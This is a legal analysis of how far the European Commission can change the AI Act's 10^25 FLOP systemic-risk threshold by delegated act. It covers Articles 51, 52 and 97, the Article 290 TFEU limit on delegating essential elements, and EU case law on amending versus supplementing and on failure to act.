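# Legal limits on changing the AI Act's systemic-risk thresholds by delegated act

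## The 10^25 threshold and the Commission's power to change it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that sorts job applications, but Chapter V covers the models on which such systems are built. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many applications. Examples include the large language models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. All providers of such models have some duties under the Act, and providers of models "with systemic risk" have more.

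If a developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train a model, the AI Act presumes that the model has the capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk class. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in about twelve days. The threshold dates from 2023, and chips and training methods have improved since. The Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the job of keeping it current by delegated act, a kind of regulation that the Commission adopts itself. Under the EU treaties, however, the legislature may not delegate the essential elements of a law. How much of the systemic-risk class the Commission can redraw on its own therefore depends on which elements count as essential.

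### Two routes into the class

Paragraph 1 of *Article 51*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets two conditions, and a model that meets either one is classified as having systemic risk. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. Under Article 3(64), a model has such capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, while the 10^25 threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

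Under point (b), the Commission can designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, if it decides that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a). It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, training compute, benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. The Commission can therefore designate a model that used far less than 10^25 FLOP if it can show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

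The compute presumption in Article 51(2) is part of the capability route, not a third condition. It settles, for the time being, whether a model has high-impact capabilities, without anyone having to evaluate it first. Today, the provider of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission and, if it disagrees with the classification, argue against it. If the threshold were 10^26, the same model could still be in the class, because it might match the frontier on benchmarks or the Commission might designate it, but somebody would first have to show that it qualified. Raising the threshold would mostly shift the work of proof from the provider to the Commission, and that shift is large because the benchmarks are contested.

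The Act defines systemic risk broadly. According to Article 3(65), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, the term covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not mention training compute, which the Act's recitals describe as only one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities.

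### Notification, rebuttal, duties and fines

Under Article 52, a provider whose model meets the capability condition must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Since developers plan their compute budgets in advance, the two weeks can start before training ends. With the notification, the provider may submit arguments that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it rejects them and the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that no provider has notified. A provider whose model the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision,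 and must give new reasons.

Article 51(2) presumes *capabilities*, while the exception in Article 52(2) concerns *risks*. A provider could argue that its model used a lot of compute inefficiently and is not very capable, or it could concede that the model is very capable and argue that it is harmless. The wording of Article 52(2) fits the harmlessness argument better, though it would be odd if providers could never contest the presumption of capabilities itself. Either way, crossing 10^25 does not permanently decide a model's legal status.

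Article 55 sets out the duties that follow from the classification. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to find its weak points and make it misbehave), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties add to those of every provider of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, information for the companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report on the Act's enforcement, the documentation exemptions for open-source models no longer apply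 once a model is in the systemic-risk class.

Since 2 August 2026, providers can be fined for breaching their duties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under Article 101 the higher of the two applies, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Refusing an information request is enough for a fine. The 7% of turnover mentioned in The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) is the ceiling for practices that the Act prohibits outright, and does not apply to Chapter V. For models already on the market before August 2025, the Commission has to wait until August 2027 to enforce the duties, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains. In late August 2026 the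 Commission sent information requests to AI companies, including Chinese ones, and by October, Arab48 reported, it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them on safety and security. It has not announced a violation.

Changing the threshold would therefore now determine whether the provider of a model between the old and new values starts out with the four duties of Article 55 and the risk of a fine for breaching them.

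### Legislative, delegated and implementing acts

EU law has several ways to make binding rules, and which one the Commission may use depends on what the rule does. The AI Act is a legislative act, meaning a law adopted by the European Parliament (directly elected) and the Council (the ministers of the member states), usually on a proposal from the Commission. To amend it in the ordinary way, the Commission has to propose a new legislative act, and the Parliament and the Council have to agree to it.

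A delegated act is quicker because only the Commission adopts it. Its basis is Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). In the European Union's consolidated text (2020), the article's first paragraph allows a legislative act to empower the Commission to "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements of the legislative act". A delegated act can therefore change the text of a law, which is unusual for an executive measure. The "essential elements of an area" are "reserved for the legislative act", and the legislature must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The treaty does not define "essential".

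Implementing acts, under Article 291 TFEU, rank a step lower. They set uniform conditions for applying a law and may neither amend nor supplement it. The Commission adopts these too, normally after a committee of member-state representatives has voted on the draft. The draft rules on how the Commission will investigate and fine model providers would be implementing acts. PPC Land calls them the "procedural engine" of enforcement, and they create no new substantive obligations. A measure replacing 10^25 with 10^26 could not be an implementing act, because it would amend the AI Act.

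Guidelines rank below all of these and are not binding in the way a law is. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on general-purpose AI models in July 2025, with an annex on training compute. Guidelines cannot change the threshold, but they can influence which models cross it by setting out what compute to count. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the lobby register of the German parliament, discusses this at length. It asks the Commission to stop requiring companies to track the compute used to generate synthetic training data. It also opposes adding the compute of a base model to that of a later modification, since a small company that slightly adjusts a model just below 10^25 could then become the provider of a systemic-risk model. Both requests would have left fewer models above the threshold without changing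 the number in Article 51(2).

### What Article 97 makes the Commission do

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Article 97 sets the conditions for using this power, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 97* gives both its old and new wording.

The Commission's power to change the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the term ends, by about the start of November 2028. When the term ends, the power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months beforehand, by about the start of May 2029.

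Before it adopts a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts whom the member states designate. These experts advise but do not vote, which is the main difference from the committees that oversee implementing acts. The Commission then notifies Parliament and the Council of the act simultaneously, and they have three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three months, and it ends early if both tell the Commission that they will not object. One institution's objection is enough to stop the act, but under Article 290(2) TFEU Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, not just of those voting, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can amend the act, so if Parliament would accept a threshold of 3 × 10^25 but the act sets it at 10^26, Parliament can only block the act and hope for a better draft.

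Finally, Parliament or the Council can revoke the delegation at any time. Revocation takes effect the day after publication or on a later date, but it leaves existing delegated acts in force. If Parliament came to regret a threshold it had let through, revoking the power would leave that threshold in place, and only a new legislative act could then restore the old one.

Together, these controls over a single measure are fairly strong, though they favour whatever the Commission puts forward because silence counts as consent. They have no effect if the Commission puts forward no measure. They also do not resolve the treaty question, because the institutions cannot waive Article 290 among themselves, so Parliament's failure to object to a delegated act cannot make an essential element non-essential.

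The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mainly postpones the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but it also amends the provisions on delegated powers. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it was published in the Official Journal as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July, entered into force three days later, and did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Point 37 of the Omnibus replaces paragraphs 2, 3 and 6 of Article 97, on duration, revocation and objection. Article 51(3) remains listed in all three. Its five-year term still runs from 1 August 2024, whereas two new delegated powers, in Articles 2(13) and 30(2), have a separate term from 27 July 2026.

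The Omnibus did not amend Article 51. The AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text as at 27 July 2026 marks every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 51 has no such mark. The threshold in paragraph 2 is still 10^25.

The re-enactment shows that Parliament and the Council did not take the power back, but it is weak evidence that anyone reconsidered how wide the power is. The drafters had to replace the three paragraphs to fit the new powers into the lists, and copying the old entries was the obvious way to do it. The re-enactment therefore gives only slight support to the argument that the legislature, by amending the Act during a public dispute about the threshold, confirmed that the Commission should deal with it.

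### Who wants a new number

In a paper of 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold, the reference criteria and the indicators for systemic-risk models before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The regulatory news service MLex reported on the paper in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). The French paper also called for a "legislative pause". The two requests are compatible only because Article 51(3) allows the Commission to update the threshold without reopening the Act.

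The submission in the German lobby register recommends a delegated act that raises the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before 2 August 2025, on the ground that 10^25 brings in less capable models than the Act was meant to cover. It calls compute the most practical proxy "for now", ahead of the amount of data or investment, and recommends direct tests of capability as an optional alternative. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) also asked for revised systemic-risk thresholds in *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook*, but tied the request to the code of practice for general-purpose models, which is a voluntary tool for showing compliance and cannot change Article 51. Writing for the BDI, Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026) later listed Article 51 among the amendments missing from the Omnibus proposal. An amendment of that kind requires the legislature.

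By the summer of 2025, France and Germany were both pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Bertuzzi also reported that researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, favoured a revision combined with a mechanism for rebuttal. Article 52(2) of the Act already provides such a mechanism, but only for exceptional cases, so the researchers presumably wanted one that providers could use more routinely. Both groups thought the number was out of date, but it is not obvious that they would agree on its replacement.

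Germany then went further, asking for new criteria for high-impact capabilities that look beyond computing power. It made the request in the wish list it sent to Brussels in autumn 2025, ahead of the Omnibus, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would change only how much computing power triggers the presumption, whereas Germany wanted to change what triggers it. It chose to ask the legislature, which left Article 51 unchanged. Part of the request might not have needed a new law, because Article 52(4) empowers the Commission to update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, and Article 51(3) allows it to supplement benchmarks and indicators.

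The Commission has collected material for such a step. In October 2025 its in-house science service published a set of studies by outside researchers, which it expected to inform work under the Act (JRC, 2025). One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities without counting FLOP. It applies principal component analysis, a statistical technique that reduces many correlated scores to a few underlying dimensions, to general benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond and HumanEval. The resulting weights are used to combine a model's benchmark results into one capability score, and a model meets the threshold if its score reaches that of a reference model. The researchers leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority, on the basis of legal, policy and risk considerations. Even with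 a better metric, the Commission would still have to make the hard choice of where to set the threshold.

### What the Commission has answered

In July 2025 the Commission seemed ready to update the threshold. Bertuzzi reported that it would brief the member states' representatives on its plan at the European AI Board meeting on 18 September. The Commission also preferred to keep the update separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules, which explains why the Omnibus proposal of November 2025 was never likely to include it.

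After that the Commission's signals became harder to read. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, described an internal list of the secondary legislation that the Commission wanted to adopt or put off in 2026. The list "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of the same report, names a review of the compute threshold among the priorities, and adds that it was unclear whether de-prioritised items were ruled out for the year. A review would not necessarily change the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the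 threshold.

The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to change the threshold. Article 51(3) provides only for changes "when necessary", and according to LexisNexis, the Commission may generally choose when to act if the basic law doesn't specify timing. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's capacity to keep up with developments. Arab48 reported that she pointed to rules covering a model's whole life cycle and to the advice of the 60-member scientific panel. She was responding to worries about AI systems that escape control, not complaints about the threshold, so it would be a stretch to read her remarks as ruling an update in or out.

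As of December 2026, there appears to be no draft delegated act under Article 51(3). The Commission normally publishes such drafts for four weeks of public feedback, so a draft at that stage would probably be known. Even if the Commission adopted an act before the end of the year, the objection period would keep the threshold at 10^25 until at least March 2027, unless Parliament and the Council both said earlier that they would not object.

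## What Article 51(3) allows, word by word

Under Article 51(3), in the consolidated text of the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" both "to amend the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and "to supplement benchmarks and indicators". It does so in light of technological developments, "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Act defines neither "threshold" nor "state of the art", so the scope of the power depends a good deal on how one reads ordinary words.

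### Thresholds in a paragraph without numbers

Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the "thresholds", in the plural, listed in paragraphs 1 and 2. Paragraph 2 contains one threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Paragraph 1 contains no number. It places a model in the systemic-risk class if the model has high-impact capabilities (point (a)) or the Commission designates it (point (b)).

The reference to paragraph 1 may be a drafting mistake. In that case the Commission can replace 10^25 with another number but cannot change the rest of the two paragraphs. This reading fits the everyday meaning of "threshold" and keeps the power narrow. But EU courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives every part of a provision some effect, and this one gives none to the words "paragraphs 1 and".

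Alternatively, the thresholds of paragraph 1 could be pass marks on benchmarks. Point (a) requires an evaluation with "indicators and benchmarks", and classifying models by benchmark requires deciding which score is high enough. The Commission could then fix a score, such as the reference-model score proposed in one of the JRC's outside studies, and revise it as models improve. This reading fits the rest of the sentence, where benchmarks and thresholds appear side by side. But paragraph 1 doesn't yet list a score, so it is hard to see what the Commission would amend. The Commission could probably set a pass mark anyway under its power to supplement benchmarks, so this reading would add little to its powers.

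On the widest reading, the threshold in paragraph 1 is the legal condition itself, much as lawyers speak of a "threshold" for liability without meaning a number. The Commission could then rewrite point (a) to require something less than high-impact capabilities, or drop the requirement of equivalence from point (b). A court would be unlikely to accept this reading. High-impact capabilities are defined in Article 3(64), which Article 51(3) doesn't mention, so the Commission could change the term in Article 51 but not its definition. The condition also needs no updating to reflect the state of the art, because the definition already compares each model with the most advanced ones. The widest reading also comes closest to breaching the treaty's ban on delegating essential elements.

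The choice among these readings affects whether the Commission can change the words of paragraph 1 by delegated act, but not whether it can replace 10^25 with 10^26.

Paragraph 2 raises a smaller version of the same problem. Its threshold applies to the cumulative computation used for a model's training, so changing what counts as training can move a model across the threshold, just as changing the number can. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, gives some guidance by referring to "activities and methods intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment" (quoted in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's science service by Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

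Erben and colleagues show how much the method of counting compute can matter. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts work on any given input, their combined training compute is 10^26 FLOP. If only the largest component counts, as Erben and colleagues recommend for practical reasons, the total is exactly 10^25, and the compute presumption doesn't apply because it requires *more* than 10^25. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute.

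Synthetic data is a harder case. The study's main criterion is whether computation directly updates the model's parameters, and generating training data with another model doesn't. But recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the methods that enhance capabilities, as Erben and colleagues concede. If "threshold" means the number alone, the Commission cannot use Article 51(3) to exclude synthetic data from the count. It could interpret paragraph 2 in guidelines, as it does now, or raise the number to offset the extra compute. If "threshold" includes the thing measured, the Commission could write a binding counting rule, though one that excluded synthetic data would contradict the recital. The narrower meaning seems more natural. People usually say that a speed limit is 50 km/h, and treat how the police measure speed as a separate question.

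### Amending the number, supplementing the benchmarks

Article 51(3) uses "amend" for thresholds and "supplement" for benchmarks and indicators. In 2016, the Court of Justice held in *Parliament v Commission*, Case C-286/14, that the difference between these verbs is legal, not just stylistic.

The case concerned the Connecting Europe Facility, an EU fund for cross-border networks such as transport links. The regulation that set up the fund empowered the Commission to adopt delegated acts "detailing the funding priorities" for transport. The Commission did this by adding a new part to an annex of the regulation. Parliament did not object to the priorities, but argued that the Commission could only adopt them in a separate act and had no power to add them to the regulation itself.

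Before the judgment, Jääskinen (2015) sided with the Commission in a non-binding opinion to the Court, *Opinion of Advocate General Jääskinen delivered on 1 October 2015*. He reasoned that when the legislature uses neither "supplement" nor "amend", it leaves the choice to the Commission. The Court disagreed. Van der Mei (2016) explains its reasoning in a note on the judgment, *Delegation of Rulemaking Powers to the European Commission post-Lisbon*. When the Commission supplements a law, it fills in details the legislature left open and must comply with the whole law as it stands. When it amends a law, it may modify or repeal non-essential elements, so it doesn't have to comply with the elements it is changing. Because the powers differ this much, the legislature has to choose between them. The Court also required a supplementing measure to be a separate act, so that readers can tell which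 power produced each part of the text. The Commission then put the priorities into *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1649* (European Commission, 2016), a separate act with "supplementing" in its title.

Van der Mei found the dispute a bit puzzling, because Parliament and the Council can object to both kinds of delegated act in the same way, but welcomed the resulting test. Under that test, a delegated act amends a law if it changes the wording of the law or its annexes, and supplements the law if it leaves the wording intact. Even small changes count as amendments. In an earlier case about visa rules, the Court had treated adding a footnote to an annex as an amendment.

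The Commission can replace 10^25 in paragraph 2 with another number, and the old number doesn't bind it. To supplement the benchmarks, however, it has to adopt a separate act that complies with the rest of the AI Act, including the definition of high-impact capabilities and the compute presumption.

A separate act that sets up a benchmark index with a pass mark could bring models into the systemic-risk class, but it could not automatically remove them. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP that reached the pass mark would have high-impact capabilities under point (a), although it is below the compute threshold. This is a legitimate use of the supplementing power, since the act would only specify an evaluation that the legislature left open. The compute presumption would still apply to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that missed the pass mark. Its provider could cite the low score when contesting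 the classification, but the Commission could not use the separate act to make a low score cancel the presumption, because this would change paragraph 2.

This is a problem for those who want benchmarks in place of compute, as Germany seemed to when it asked for criteria beyond computing power. The Commission could try amending the threshold to have two parts, for example more than 10^25 FLOP *and* a minimum score. It would have to argue that this combined test is still an amended version of the threshold in paragraph 2. The objection is that the legislature mentioned benchmarks in the same sentence and gave the Commission only a power to supplement them. Parliament might well contest this too, since it went to court over the fund's annex even though it accepted all of the content.

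### Which way the state of the art points

The Commission's clearest power is to replace the number, but the clause does not specify whether the new number should be higher or lower. One of its two examples supports raising it and the other supports lowering it.

Algorithmic improvements are better training methods, model designs or data that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP now takes a third as much, a threshold of 10^25 no longer covers every model that has it, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Increased hardware efficiency means more operations for the same money or electricity. It doesn't change how many operations a given capability takes, but it lets more developers afford 10^25 of them. More models then exceed the threshold, including many that are far from the frontier, which is a reason to raise it.

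The examples reflect two ideas of what the threshold is for. If it is meant to catch every model at a fixed level of capability, it has to fall as algorithms improve. When the compute needed for that level shrinks by a factor *a* each year, the threshold after *t* years should be 10^25 / *a*^*t*. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it has to rise with the compute their developers use. When the largest training runs grow by a factor *g* each year, the threshold should be 10^25 × *g*^*t*. The second formula omits algorithmic progress because the newest models benefit from it too, and a developer with the same methods still needs about as much compute to match them.

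Erben and colleagues put *g* at four to five, the factor by which the training compute of notable models grew each year between 2018 and 2024. There is no equally firm figure for *a*. They describe experiments at frontier scale as prohibitively expensive and judge, with high uncertainty, that compute has grown faster than algorithms have improved. The table below therefore assumes that *a* is three, with two and four as lower and upper values. It covers three years, roughly the time since Parliament and the Council reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, and assumes that compute kept growing at the earlier rate.

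| What the threshold follows | Assumed change per year | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed level of capability | Compute needed falls to a half | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| A fixed level of capability | Compute needed falls to a third | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| A fixed level of capability | Compute needed falls to a quarter | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| The largest training runs | Compute used grows fourfold | 6.4 × 10^26 |
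| The largest training runs | Compute used grows fivefold | 1.25 × 10^27 |

With a factor of three for algorithms and five for compute, the results are more than 3,000 times apart. Even with the mildest assumptions in the table, a factor of two for algorithms and four for compute, they are about 500 times apart. Better measurements would narrow the range of each result but wouldn't close the gap, because the two calculations measure different things.

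The upper figures are too high to serve as thresholds, because a threshold at the scale of the largest run would cover little besides that run. One option in the study is to set the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training runs. If those runs used about 10^25 FLOP when the legislature agreed on the number, this rule would now give a threshold between 6.4 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26, close to the 10^26 that Erben and colleagues recommend.

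The wording better supports a threshold that follows the frontier than one tied to a fixed level of capability. The standard for high-impact capabilities moves, so a threshold tied to the capabilities of 2023 would gradually stop indicating them. "State of the art" also normally means the current best. And the mention of hardware efficiency would be pointless if the threshold followed a fixed capability, because more efficient chips don't change the number of operations that a capability requires.

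The other example, algorithmic improvements, loses some of its purpose if the threshold follows the frontier, but not all, because developers don't all adopt better methods at the same time. A developer with an unusually efficient method can match the frontier with much less compute than its rivals. The study cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as examples of falling compute requirements. The larger these differences are, the further below the largest training runs the threshold needs to be. Both examples therefore make sense if the threshold rises with the frontier but stays far enough below it to cover efficient developers.

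The purpose of the systemic-risk class supports the opposite view. If a 2023 model could do serious harm, a new model with the same capabilities can do the same harm, even if it is not among the best and took much less compute to train. Erben and colleagues accept that capabilities spread like this, but would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also catch many older systems. They prefer the Act's other mechanisms, and point out that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. But designation is also tied to the frontier, because it requires capabilities or impact equivalent to those in point (a). The word "impact" gives the Commission some room, for instance to designate a widely used model that has fallen behind, though it doesn't clearly cover a dangerous model that is obscure and no longer advanced.

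The study treats the choice as one of policy. In its view, science alone can't determine whether the aim should be to learn early what is coming, from the few models that first cross the threshold, or to cover all models at a given capability level. It nevertheless recommends compute thresholds for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the Commission followed this advice, it would be using a delegated act to settle a question that the legislature left open or settled only by implication.

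A new threshold would also go out of date quickly. At four- to fivefold annual growth, the largest training runs grow by 40 to 50% during the three months that Parliament and the Council have to object to a delegated act, and they roughly double in six months. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and setting it to allow for the growth expected before the next review. They also want regulators to publish projected ranges, so that developers don't discover partway through a training run, which typically takes two to six months, that the rules have changed. Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024), in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, had pointed out while the Act was still a draft that delegated acts help the law keep pace with technology but make it less predictable for those who have to follow it.

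The Commission could try to avoid constant revisions by amending paragraph 2 to replace the number with a formula, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. But the duty to adopt delegated acts "when necessary" seems to presuppose a fresh decision each time. Under a formula, the threshold would change without a new decision to which Parliament and the Council could object. Providers also might not know whether they were above the threshold, since developers rarely publish their training compute.

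### Reasons that have nothing to do with the state of the art

Many of the arguments for a higher threshold concern the burden on companies and the regulator. France and Germany wanted to ease it for local firms, and Erben and colleagues list the regulator's capacity among the main factors in setting the threshold. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, and the AI Office could hardly examine hundreds of models in depth.

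A shortage of staff is a sensible reason to regulate fewer models, but it isn't a technological development. The words "such as" leave the list open, but only to other technological developments. Changing a threshold because the regulator is small or compliance is expensive doesn't make it reflect the state of the art any better. The study's remaining factor, that a capability becomes less dangerous as society adapts to it, is a borderline case. Some of that adaptation is technological, such as defensive AI tools, but it changes how much harm a model can do without changing how the model compares with the most advanced ones.

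The Commission can often make the same change for a reason that Article 51(3) allows. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26, partly to keep the number of models manageable and partly because 10^25 would catch models of earlier generations that probably don't pose systemic risks. The Commission could base a delegated act on the second reason. The number of models above 10^25 would support it, since a hundred models can't all be among the most advanced. The limit on reasons would matter more if the Commission wanted to raise the threshold further than the technology justified, for example to 10^27 to spare European companies.

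A judgment of the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, supports the same conclusion. The Commission had delayed rules on chemicals that affect the hormone system, arguing that its draft might disturb the internal market. The General Court answered that the legislature had already balanced trade against health, and that the Commission could not question that balance when it used a delegated power. The case was about a delay, not a new threshold, so the comparison isn't exact. But the principle would make it hard to defend a new threshold on the ground that the Act's duties cost too much.

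### Whether the Commission has to act

That judgment, in Case T-521/14, *Sweden v Commission*, is also the best guide to the words "shall adopt". An EU regulation on biocidal products, which are substances for controlling harmful organisms, barred in principle the approval of active substances that disrupt the hormone system and left the scientific criteria to the Commission. *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), a note by the Council of the European Union's lawyers, quotes the provision: "No later than 13 December 2013, the Commission shall adopt delegated acts" specifying the criteria.

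The Commission published draft criteria, which drew criticism in the summer of 2013. Sweden complained in October, and the Commission then missed the deadline. In February 2014 the Commission replied that it intended to carry out an impact assessment and a public consultation. In May, after a formal request to act, it said the work was still going on. Sweden sued in July, bringing an action for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU. In these comparatively rare actions, a court can declare that an EU institution has unlawfully done nothing. Parliament, the Council and four member states intervened on Sweden's side.

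The General Court of the European Union ruled for Sweden in December 2015. According to its press release, *By failing to adopt measures concerning the specification of scientific criteria* (2015), the court found that the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" and rejected its reasons for missing the deadline. Criticism of the draft criteria did not affect the duty to act on time. The regulation did not require an impact assessment, and even if it had, the Commission would still have had to meet the deadline. Nor could the Commission treat the deadline as a mere target, since the legislature had never changed it and the Commission had never proposed changing it.

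Article 51(3) also uses the words "shall adopt", so the Commission may not ignore the threshold altogether. But the article sets no deadline, and the duty arises only "when necessary". The duty is therefore conditional, and it is hardly precise, because it leaves open both the timing and the direction of the change. The excuses in the biocides case failed largely because there was a deadline. Without one, a Commission that wants to consult, commission studies or wait for better benchmarks can answer that it is still finding out whether a change is necessary.

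The legislature can set a date when it wants one. The funding provision in *Parliament v Commission* also set one, requiring the Commission to adopt a delegated act by 22 December 2014.

The duty in Article 51(3) has meaning even without a date. If the evidence left no reasonable doubt that 10^25 had ceased to reflect the state of the art, the condition would be met and "shall" would bind the Commission, as it did in the biocides case. A claimant would have some support for this, since governments, industry groups and the study for the Commission's own science service have all called for a change. The claimant would not have to show which number is right, just as Sweden did not have to say what the scientific criteria should be. The two purposes conflict, however, and the Commission could point out that 10^25 lies between the results they produce and defend it as a middle course. This is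 poor engineering, because a number between the two results serves neither purpose properly, but a court that only has to decide whether a change was *necessary* might still accept it.

The procedure also favours the Commission. A claimant must formally ask an institution to act before bringing an action for failure to act, and the institution can end its inaction by defining its position. In the biocides case, the General Court held that the Commission's replies about ongoing work did not define its position. A reasoned letter stating that the 10^25 threshold still reflects the state of the art probably would. The claimant would then have to challenge the refusal, but would at least have the Commission's reasons in writing.

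Even a successful action produces only a declaration. The Commission must then take the steps needed to comply, including writing the missing act itself. Roger (2017) noted in the subtitle of her comment on the case, *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars*, that the court might "need to strike back later". Sweden waited more than 17 months from its application to the judgment, although the General Court had given the case priority. At the growth rates in the study by Erben and colleagues, the largest training runs would become seven to ten times bigger in that time, so any threshold a claimant had in mind when it sued would probably be out of date by the time it won.

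## What counts as an essential element

A delegated act can stay within the words of Article 51(3) and still be unlawful, because Article 290 TFEU reserves the essential elements of a law for the legislature. If the 10^25 threshold is such an element, the Commission cannot change it, and Parliament and the Council had no right to give it that power. The meaning of "essential" comes from judgments of the Court of Justice, the most important of which concern export deposits, fraud by sheep farmers and the interception of boats at sea by border guards.

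### Export deposits and sheep premiums

The idea of an essential element is almost forty years older than Article 290 and goes back to the European Court of Justice's *Arrêt de la Cour du 17/12/1970* (1970), better known as *Köster*, Case 25/70. The higher administrative court of Hesse had referred a dispute between a company, Köster, Berodt & Co., and the German import and storage agency for grain and animal feed. At the time, the Council alone adopted laws on farm markets, and the Commission filled in the details. Under one of the Commission's rules, an exporter had to put down a deposit to get a licence and lost the deposit if the goods did not leave in time.

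The Court held that the Commission could make the deposit rule, because the Council had to settle only the basic elements of a matter itself and the deposit was not one of them. *Limits to delegation under Article 290 TFEU* (Chamon, 2018) describes the treaty's ban on delegating essential elements as codifying this judgment.

From the beginning, the Council also refused to delegate powers to the Commission without some political control, as Schutze (2011) notes in *‘Delegated’ Legislation in the (new) European Union*. The limit in *Köster* differs because it applies even when the politicians are content with what the Commission has done.

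The European Court of Justice explained "essential" more fully in *Federal Republic of Germany v Commission of the European Communities* (1992), Case C-240/90. The Council had created a premium for sheep farmers and a scheme of temporary income aid, and had left the detailed rules to the Commission, which added penalties. A farmer who claimed the premium for more sheep than he had, deliberately or through serious negligence, lost it for that marketing year and the next. A farmer who obtained income aid through serious irregularities had to repay it with interest, pay a surcharge of normally 30% of the wrongly paid aid, and go without such aid for 12 months.

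Germany asked the Court to annul the surcharges and the exclusions. It argued that penalties going beyond repayment affect the fundamental rights of individuals, so only the legislature may create them. The Court dismissed the case, holding that only provisions that give concrete shape to the fundamental guidelines of Community policy are essential. The penalties were not essential because they supported choices the Council had already made, by protecting the money set aside for them. The Court also accepted an empowerment in very general terms, but Article 290 would no longer allow an empowerment so general.

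In a later dispute over the EU's milk levy, the European Court of Justice repeated this test when considering a mandatory penalty for dairies that submitted their annual statements late. It noted that the Council had already set the essential rules of the scheme. A rule was therefore not essential merely because it imposed a financial burden on private parties, even as a punishment.

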